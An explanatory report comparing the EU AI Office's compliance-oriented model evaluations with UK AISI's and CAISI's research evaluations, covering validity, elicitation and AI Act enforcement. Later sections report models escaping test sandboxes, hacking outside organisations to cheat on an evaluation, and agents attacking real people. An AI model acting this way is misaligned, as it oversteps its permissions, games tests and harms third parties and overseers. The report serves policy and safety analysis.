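# Evaluating AI models for legal compliance and for research: whether government institutes can share one methodology

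## What the two kinds of evaluation are and who carries them out

A model evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model under conditions the tester has set in advance. AI companies evaluate their own models, and since late 2023 several governments have set up bodies to test these models too. Governments have two reasons for testing. A compliance evaluation tests a model to find out whether its provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the market) has met a legal duty. A research evaluation tests a model to learn what it can do, how it behaves or how to measure it, and does not lead to a legal finding.

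The European Union's AI Office needs compliance evaluations because it supervises providers under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mostly do research. The difference is one of degree, because the AI Office also has to watch for risks that no rule covers, and the two institutes test models partly to advise their governments on security and policy.

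### A simple evaluation, and what can go wrong with it

Suppose a tester wants to know how good a model is at breaking into computers. The tester writes 100 tasks. In each one the model gets a small program with a security flaw in it, and has to exploit the flaw to read a secret string of characters. The scoring rule is that the right string counts as a success and anything else as a failure. The model comes back with 62 correct strings, so its success rate is 62%. (The figures in this example are imaginary.)

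That number depends a good deal on how hard the tester tried. With a one-line instruction and no tools, the same model might have found only 35 strings. Elicitation is the work on prompts, tools and settings that brings out what a model can do before anyone measures it. Here it could mean giving the model a command line, letting it run its own code, or rewriting the instruction until the model no longer stops too early. After weak elicitation, a low score can easily be mistaken for evidence that the model is harmless. The right amount of elicitation depends on the purpose of the test. Someone worried about a determined attacker wants to see the model's best performance, but someone who wants to know what ordinary users get should test it under ordinary settings. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the AI Security Institute's list of practices on which government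 testers from ten jurisdictions agree, allows for both.

The construct is the ability or tendency that the tester means to measure, which for the 62% score is skill at attacking computers. The tasks only stand in for it. If the tester took them from a public competition whose solutions are on the web, the model may have seen the answers during training, and the score then partly measures memory. Tendencies are harder to measure than abilities. A test of how often a model deceives its users also needs a scoring rule, and somebody has to decide what counts as deception.

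A result has internal validity if it is accurate for the test setting and free of errors of method. Suppose that in eight of the 100 tasks the tester left the secret string by mistake in a file that the model could open, and the model opened it each time. The scoring rule would record eight successes, but without those tasks the model has solved 54 of 92, or about 59%. Mistakes can also lower the score. If one of the programs is broken so that no one could exploit it, the scoring rule records a failure on an impossible task. Reading the transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what the model did, is a good way to catch both kinds of mistake.

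External validity is a separate requirement, that a result also holds for the model outside the test setting. The tester could fix every leaked string and broken program and still know little about how the model would perform in real break-ins, because a company's network has thousands of machines, flaws that nobody planted, and people watching for intruders. The model might get into almost no real networks, or it might do better than the test suggests if an attacker can let it try ten thousand times.

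Even a clean test leaves some statistical uncertainty. If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a large set of similar tasks, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 0.05, so the model's success rate across the whole set is plausibly between 52% and 72%.

A test is repeatable if the same team gets consistent results when it reruns the test with the same set-up. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs will rarely match exactly. If a model always solves 50 tasks, never solves 30, and solves another 20 six times out of ten, its average score is 62. The standard deviation between runs is √(20 × 0.6 × 0.4), about 2.2 tasks, so nearly all reruns will score between 57 and 67. A rerun that scored 45 would suggest that something had changed, perhaps because the provider had updated the model without announcing it. This range is narrower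 than the one in the previous paragraph because the tasks stay the same and only the model's random choices vary. A repeatable result can still be wrong; for example, the eight leaked strings would leak in every run.

Reproducibility means that others can obtain a consistent result from the same data, code and conditions. To reproduce the 62%, a second institute would need the tasks, the scoring code, the prompts and tools, and access to the same version of the model. Without the prompts it might get 48%, and neither institute could tell whether the model or the elicitation caused the difference. People often use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" interchangeably. The AI Security Institute's list, for example, recommends that evaluations be repeatable but explains this as letting others replicate the results, which is reproducibility as defined here.

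### Where each kind of evaluation ends

Both kinds of evaluation can start from the same 100 tasks. They part ways over what the tester does with the score.

A research evaluation produces an estimate or a discovery. The tester might report that the model solves about 62% of such tasks, give or take ten points, compared with 41% for last year's model. Or the tester might notice in the transcripts that the model obtained one of its strings through a flaw that nobody had planted, which is arguably more interesting than the score. Nobody has to make a decision based on the result, and if the estimate is wrong, the next team can correct it.

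A compliance evaluation ends in a finding about whether a provider has met a legal duty. For example, a rule might require a provider to add extra safeguards once its model scores above 50% on this test. The tester then has to say whether the model crossed that threshold and whether the provider added the safeguards, and the provider may dispute either answer. If the rule instead requires only that a provider test its model competently before release, the score hardly matters. The finding depends on whether the provider's own elicitation was good enough, so a provider may have complied or broken the law whether its model scores high or low.

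### The three bodies

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). The Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. The AI Act classes the most advanced of these as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and gives their providers extra duties. Of the three bodies, only the AI Office can act against a provider on the basis of an evaluation result. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, working through the Office, can demand access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

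The British body is older: the government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) describes the change as a shift in focus towards national security and crime. In July 2026 the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) listed the institute's work as safety and security research, model evaluation and international coordination.

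UK AISI does not enforce rules and can use its results only to advise the government and publish. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared its functions with those of the AI Office and found that only the AI Office supervises the application of rules and investigates possible infringements. However, UK AISI had far more testing experience. By March 2025, when the comparison appeared, it had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation of its own.

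The American body has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name follows the US government's switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The change doesn't mean that the centre now tests a different kind of machine. The centre's April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 still carries the name CAISI.

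CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. According to SSTI's account of the June 2025 announcement, its tasks include developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, helping industry write voluntary standards, and making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. The latest renaming seems to have left this mandate largely unchanged. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, now on "commercial SI systems". Nothing in the mandate lets CAISI fine a company or keep a model off the market. It depends on companies agreeing to give it access, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in early agreements with NIST that covered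 their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

CAISI used to publish some of its results, and its handling of them has changed more than its mandate has. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still issues guidance. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using a model, with comments open until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven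 Uplift* (2026).

The centre's place in government is also unsettled. ABC News reported that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and that the head of NIST runs it because it has no permanent director. White House officials have asked its staff to report to them informally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics worry that the White House could soften or withhold the centre's findings.

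The US also has a second testing process, which CAISI doesn't lead. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), President Trump directed several departments to build a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST's director has only a consulting role. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

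This arrangement doesn't fully fit either definition. The NSA compares a model with a threshold and announces a yes or a no. This resembles a compliance evaluation, but developers have no duty that the result could show they had broken. CAISI's own work is somewhat ambiguous in the same way. NIST says that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to support AI evaluation. A buyer who tests a product before paying for it also wants a judgment on it, though not a legal one.

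The AI Office does research as well as enforcement. In the comparison by Thurnherr and colleagues, its tasks include developing evaluation tools, methods and benchmarks, and monitoring for unforeseen risks. UK AISI also has both of those tasks. On that evidence, the two bodies differ mainly in that the AI Office also does enforcement work.

### The Network, and the question of a shared methodology

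All three bodies already meet in one forum. The US institute founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK took over as coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the new name as shifting the emphasis from safety institutions to the science of measurement.

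A network devoted to measurement is a good place to develop common methods because its members don't have to agree on how to use the measurements. A shared methodology would cover how testers choose tasks, how much elicitation they do, how they score and check the results, and what they report. The AI Office could use it to gather evidence for a finding that a provider may contest. UK AISI and CAISI could use it to learn about models that keep changing, with tests they may want to alter halfway through. It is an open question whether one methodology can serve both purposes.

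## How evaluation works as proof of compliance in the EU

In the EU, providers run most of the tests that show whether they have met their duties. A provider evaluates its model, decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and reports the results and the decision to the AI Office. The Office can then ask questions, and if the answers don't satisfy it, it can test the model itself. By early December 2026 it had asked many questions, but it seems not to have tested any model under its new powers.

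### The case for making evaluation a duty

Supporters of this system argue that when testing is voluntary, a company can refuse to let a government institute test its model, or agree so late that the testers get only three days. A company that spends two months on testing also falls two months behind any rival that skips it. Brussels has been warning that fierce competition pushes powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A legal duty to test makes skipping the tests less attractive because it binds every provider that offers a model of this class in the EU, whether the company is French, American or Chinese.

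A legal duty also gives the provider a strong reason to check the tester's work. A regulator that wants to fine a provider over a test result has to show the provider its case and let it respond. This is slow, but it's a decent way to catch mistakes. In the imaginary hacking test, a provider that stood to lose 3% of its turnover over the score would read the transcripts line by line and probably find the eight leaked strings sooner than a friendly reviewer would.

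Finally, the Commission can act on the result of an evaluation. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms came under that law's main duties in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that they still mattered, because platforms that might have treated the rules as a formality adjusted when they saw the Commission asking detailed questions. The Commission also fines AI providers directly, while the EU's data protection law relies on national authorities in 27 countries, some of them short of staff and inconsistent.

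The comparison with the platforms is plausible, though Christoph offers no measure of how much they changed. Christoph also describes how the AI Act could fail, by producing paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement without providing useful information about safety. Some of the law's supporters have a similar worry. In an open letter that Uuk reported in November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results. So the strength of the case depends on how much the AI Office can learn from a provider's tests, and on what it can do when it doubts the results.

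### What the provider has to do

Article 55(1) of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk four extra duties. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reprints the definition of a systemic risk, which is one that comes from the high-impact capabilities of these models and can spread widely, with significant effects on the EU market, public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

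The wording of the first duty matters most for a shared methodology. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, providers must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things.

It is hard for a protocol to be both "standardised" and "state of the art". Once people agree on a standard protocol, they usually leave it unchanged for years, but methods for testing AI models go out of date in months. A task set that separates strong models from weak ones in spring may no longer do so by autumn, because every new model solves it. Providers may therefore have to choose between an agreed protocol that is out of date and a better test that no standard covers. The Act doesn't resolve this conflict and leaves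 the detail to codes of practice and technical standards.

#### The legal status of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers who sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes.

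Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, a provider that meets a European harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authority takes its product to be lawful as far as the standard covers the duty in question. Providers can rely on the Code until such a standard appears, but the AI Office doesn't have to presume that they comply. A signatory still has to show that it did what the Code describes. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

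In practice, the Code seems to be the benchmark even for providers that haven't signed it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers from the Office's first questions that it expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Christoph cites Commission guidelines under which signatories can expect more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers systemic risk. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the European Commission's list of signatories.

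The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, but not merely for breaking the Code, which isn't law. A signatory that skips a step of the Code mainly loses its easiest way to prove that it complied with the Act. It could still argue that it met Article 55 by other means, but nobody has tried this yet, so it is unknown how well the argument would work.

#### From the first test to the Model Report

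Under the Safety and Security chapter, the provider first writes a framework that sets out how it will assess and handle systemic risks. It then identifies the risks that its model might pose. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. During development, the provider runs lighter evaluations at points it has fixed in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute. It must complete the full assessment before release.

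Measure 3.2 covers the evaluations in that full assessment. They must be at least state of the art and suit both the model and the risk. The provider can choose among methods, and the Code gives a long list of examples. These range from simple sets of questions with known answers to uplift studies, which take months and compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The list also includes "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait so they can study it. A separate appendix sets out how rigorous the evaluations must be, including how much effort the provider must put into elicitation.

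The same measure also requires open-ended testing, in which the provider explores the model without a fixed list of tasks, looking for unexpected behaviour, the limits of what the model can do, and properties that nobody designed. This is research by almost any definition, but here it is part of a compliance duty, because a fixed test can only measure dangers its designers had already thought of. In the imaginary hacking test, the model's ability to find flaws nobody had planted was discovered only because a tester read the transcripts of the 100 tasks.

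But open-ended testing is awkward to require by law. A provider can easily prove that it ran 100 tasks and scored them correctly. To prove that it searched properly for unexpected behaviour, it can only show how many people spent how many hours, what tools they had, what they tried and what they wrote down. If a dangerous behaviour turns up six months after release, the AI Office can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the provider searched badly or searched well and was unlucky. To decide, an official would need some idea of what a competent search looked like at the time. The people who know this at present are mostly at the companies and at institutes like UK AISI.

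After testing, the provider decides whether to proceed. Suppose (the figures are imaginary again) that under a provider's framework, a model that can solve more than half of the 100 hacking tasks has reached a systemic risk tier, a measurable level of risk that calls for stronger safeguards. The model solves 62. The provider adds filters that block requests for help with attacks, restricts the most capable version to customers whose identity it has checked, and tests whether attackers can get around both safeguards. Under the Code, it may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold the model back or restrict it, or add more safeguards and repeat the assessment.

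The provider sets the tiers, runs the tests, and decides whether to go ahead. It then sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally before placing the model on the market. The report describes the model, explains the tiers and tests, and gives the reasons for going ahead. If the full report isn't ready, the provider can send an interim version and complete it within 15 working days, as long as the Office accepts that the provider is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the provider generally has to update the report at least every six months.

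The provider doesn't have to wait for permission at any point in this sequence. The Model Report is more like a tax return than an application for a drug licence: the provider makes its own assessment and files it, and the AI Office may ask questions later. This keeps releases quick, and the AI Office doesn't need enough staff to re-examine every model, but a model can reach the market with an unreliable evaluation.

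### What the Commission can do

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice. The AI Office had been holding these talks with providers for a year before it could compel answers, and it planned to continue them afterwards. It reserves its formal powers for cases where the talks aren't enough.

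The first formal step is a request for documents or information under Article 91. The Office can ask for a Model Report, the technical documentation, or an explanation of how the provider ran a particular test. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can send a second one, and the provider risks a fine if it doesn't answer that either, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

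#### Two reasons to test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on either of two grounds. The first is to assess whether the provider complies with its duties, if the information the Office got under Article 91 was insufficient. The second is to investigate risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. The Panel is a body of 60 independent experts that advises the Office. The words "in particular" suggest that the Office can start such an investigation without an alert.

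The two grounds call for different tests, even of the same model. Suppose the Office wants to know whether the provider in the example complied. It has the provider's score of 62 and a vague answer to its question about elicitation. It could rerun the 100 tasks with better tools and more attempts. If the model solves 81, the provider's test probably missed a lot. That still doesn't establish a breach, because the duty is to use the state of the art, and the Office would have to show that a competent tester could have got 81 on the day the provider ran its test. Elicitation improves quickly, and a method published four months after the release can't count against a provider that didn't know it.

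If the Office is investigating a systemic risk, that last difficulty disappears, because nobody has to be at fault. The Office wants to know how dangerous the model is now, using the best methods available, and it can drop the provider's 100 tasks and try another method. It may well find a serious risk even if the provider did everything right. So the AI Act allows an authority that can impose fines to carry out what amounts to research evaluation.

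An evaluation result can have consequences even without a breach. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. The strongest measures under Article 93 are restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. A provider can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and then drop the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the rules.

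Before asking for access to a model, the Office may hold a structured dialogue under Article 92, in which the provider explains its internal testing and safeguards. The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

#### How much access the testers get

The European Commission adopted the practical rules on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

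Article 2 of the regulation gives testers unusually broad access. The Commission must specify the access it needs, and that access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. Within that limit, it may ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. This can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds), the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

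Each of these items addresses a problem that testers face. Outside testers often have access to a model only through the interface that paying customers use. Its filters may hide what the model could do for someone who bypassed them, and its usage limits may prevent testers from attempting a task ten thousand times. The regulation therefore lets the Commission set minimum requirements for speed and volume. With access to the weights, testers can also retrain the model slightly so that it no longer refuses requests, which shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

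The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could read the testers' prompts could train its next model on them, and the next score would mean very little. It could also work out what the Office suspected and fix only that.

Switching off the logs, though, makes it harder for the provider to contest the result. If the Office says that the model solved 81 tasks and the provider has no record of the session, the provider can't check for leaked answers or scoring errors until the Commission shows it the evidence. The regulation's rules on access to the Commission's file apply only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. A shared methodology could help here, even if the institutes agreed only on which records a tester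 must keep.

#### From findings to fines

Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation lets the Commission use all these powers before it opens formal proceedings. Opening proceedings means it is considering a fine. If it is still considering one after investigating, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. Article 7 then gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing and submit evidence. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes that serve only as evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, but it can extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons.

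Three weeks is a short time to dispute a model evaluation. A provider that thinks the Office's figure of 81 is wrong would have to get the tasks and scoring code, rebuild the set-up, rerun the tests, read a few thousand pages of transcripts, and have lawyers turn the result into a submission. A large company could do this in time, especially now that AI agents can do much of the reading, but a small one would probably ask for an extension. The 21 days are only a minimum, and the Commission would have good reason to allow longer for technical evidence if it wanted its decision to hold up in court.

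In urgent cases, Article 5 also allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. This takes much less evidence than a fine, and a quick, rough evaluation might be enough. If a model is dangerous but its provider appears to have met all its duties, the Commission has to use Article 93 instead.

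The procedure can end in a fine under Article 101. The Commission may impose one only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, according to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whether the provider broke the Act's rules, gave incomplete or misleading information, ignored a measure under Article 93, or refused access to a model for evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but the article makes no such distinction.

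Because the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, the quality of its own work matters. A provider would struggle to deny negligence if it ran its hacking test with a one-line instruction and no tools when its own engineers routinely got twice the score with better instructions and tools.

The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct it punishes. Each request for information or for access to a model restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time the case spends before the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission can also reopen a closed case, for example if the provider's information turns out to have been misleading or if the model's risks change significantly. Either the provider or the Commission may therefore need records to reconstruct an evaluation years later, when the model has long been off the market.

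The Digital Omnibus on AI amended parts of the AI Act in 2026, but it doesn't appear to have changed this procedure. The European Commission's online edition of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the Omnibus added or altered, and none of them are in Article 92. In May, while the Omnibus was still being negotiated, Christoph expected Articles 91 to 93 to remain unchanged. The maximum fine is also unchanged. However, the Omnibus extended the Office's supervision to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and to those that form part of very large online platforms.

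### Practice since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and notes that they were headed "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thinks understated their importance. On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which fits Mätzler's date. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives 1 September, but that is when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing.

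More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer a second set of questions, about safety and security, but not all of them did, because the Office had already been in close contact with several. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. At least in her summary, these questions were all about how a company works, not how well a model performed on a test.

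The harder cases came from two incidents during testing in the summer. Two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during a test and broke into the systems of three outside organisations. The incidents strongly support open-ended testing, although breaches of outside systems are a very bad way to discover unexpected behaviour.

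The Commission's public tone hardened. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for these providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. The same day, *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

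The Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk noted in November. That last question is closer to research than to enforcement, because it is about where the technology is going and a provider could answer it fully without revealing anything about whether it had complied.

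It isn't clear that the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research activities, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this puts testing out of the Commission's reach. People familiar with the Commission's thinking believe that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Article 55(1)(b), in Prighter's copy, gives this view some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. If that duty covers a model during internal testing, the exemption must be narrower than the lawyers think. A court may have to decide. If the lawyers win, the AI Office could judge how well a provider evaluated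 a model it went on to sell, but would have little authority over whether the evaluation itself was safe to run.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If that is accurate, no Article 92 evaluation of either company's models had begun. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation of any other provider's model either.

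One explanation is that the Office can test a model for compliance only once the provider's information has proved insufficient, and it was still reading the answers. That doesn't explain why it hasn't used the other ground, the investigation of systemic risk. That ground has no such condition, and two escapes in one summer would seem to justify an investigation.

Staff numbers may be part of the reason. In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people, which may be the same unit counted differently. These people have to read Model Reports, talk to providers and prepare cases as well as test models. Pour Demain has recommended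 at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

The Office has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with one part of the contract set aside for evaluating AI agents, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, and that his work includes model testing. The Office can also appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf.

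The Commission could well impose the first fine under Article 101 without any of them having tested a model. If it opens proceedings over the summer's incidents, it can build much of its case from the companies' own documents: what they knew about their models, how they had secured the test environment, and what they had written down about the risk beforehand. For now, the AI Office therefore needs a methodology mainly to judge other people's evaluations.

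## How the UK and US institutes evaluate models to learn about them

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can penalise a company over a result, so they can change a test halfway through without defending the change to a provider's lawyers. They often do, and much of their published work is about mistakes in their own earlier tests.

### The case for exploring

Models change faster than rules do. UK AISI tracks a model's hacking ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled person. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models it tested that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend by a wide margin. At 4.7 months per doubling, the horizon grows almost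 sixfold in a year, so an agreed test quickly becomes outdated.

A model may also have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to write a rule about. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, into a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to see what it could learn about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Later in the year, during a routine hacking test, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. By 28 September the institute had a new evaluation for this kind of behaviour, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

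The incident is an uncomfortable example for the institute because its own testing put outsiders at risk and it had to tighten the security of its test environment afterwards.

Nobody has settled how to run these tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 AI models on three common benchmarks to show that a different statistical model often estimates the uncertainty in a score more precisely than the older calculation. A law that required the older calculation would have kept testers from switching.

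All this is a strong argument for letting some evaluators explore, but a weaker one against fixed tests. An institute that changed its tasks and limits each time would discover a lot, but it couldn't measure trends across models. UK AISI could estimate how quickly hacking ability doubles only because it had given many models similar tasks under the same limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

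### A UK AISI evaluation from start to finish

The institute first chooses a question. Since November 2023 it has tested models in fields that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls "critical to national security and public safety". They include chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, AI's influence on people, and how well a model's safeguards work. For GPT-5.5, one question was how much of a cyber attack the model could carry out on its own.

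UK AISI uses two kinds of task to test models on cyber attacks, according to its comparison of open and closed models. Narrow tasks, at four levels of difficulty, each test a specific skill, like the imaginary hacking test with its secret strings. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model must plan and carry out a long attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Ranges are expensive to build, but they partly address the concern about external validity, because a model that is good at isolated puzzles may still fail partway through a long sequence of steps.

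Then the testers work on elicitation. They give the model a command line, a programming language and a framework that lets it act, see the result and act again. For very long attempts, they add a tool that condenses the earlier history so the model doesn't lose track of what it has done. In July 2025 the institute published a protocol for elicitation that separates the tasks used to tune the set-up from those used for the final score. Some elicitation needs the developer's help. For example, when UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they compared it with American models whose system-level safeguards were switched off for the test.

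Running the evaluations mostly takes time and money. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest narrow tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. It finished one reverse-engineering task, which could take a human expert about 12 hours, in under 11 minutes. It completed one range, "The Last Ones", in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 56%. No model completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. More recently, the institute released optstop, a tool that keeps running the tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops the others early.

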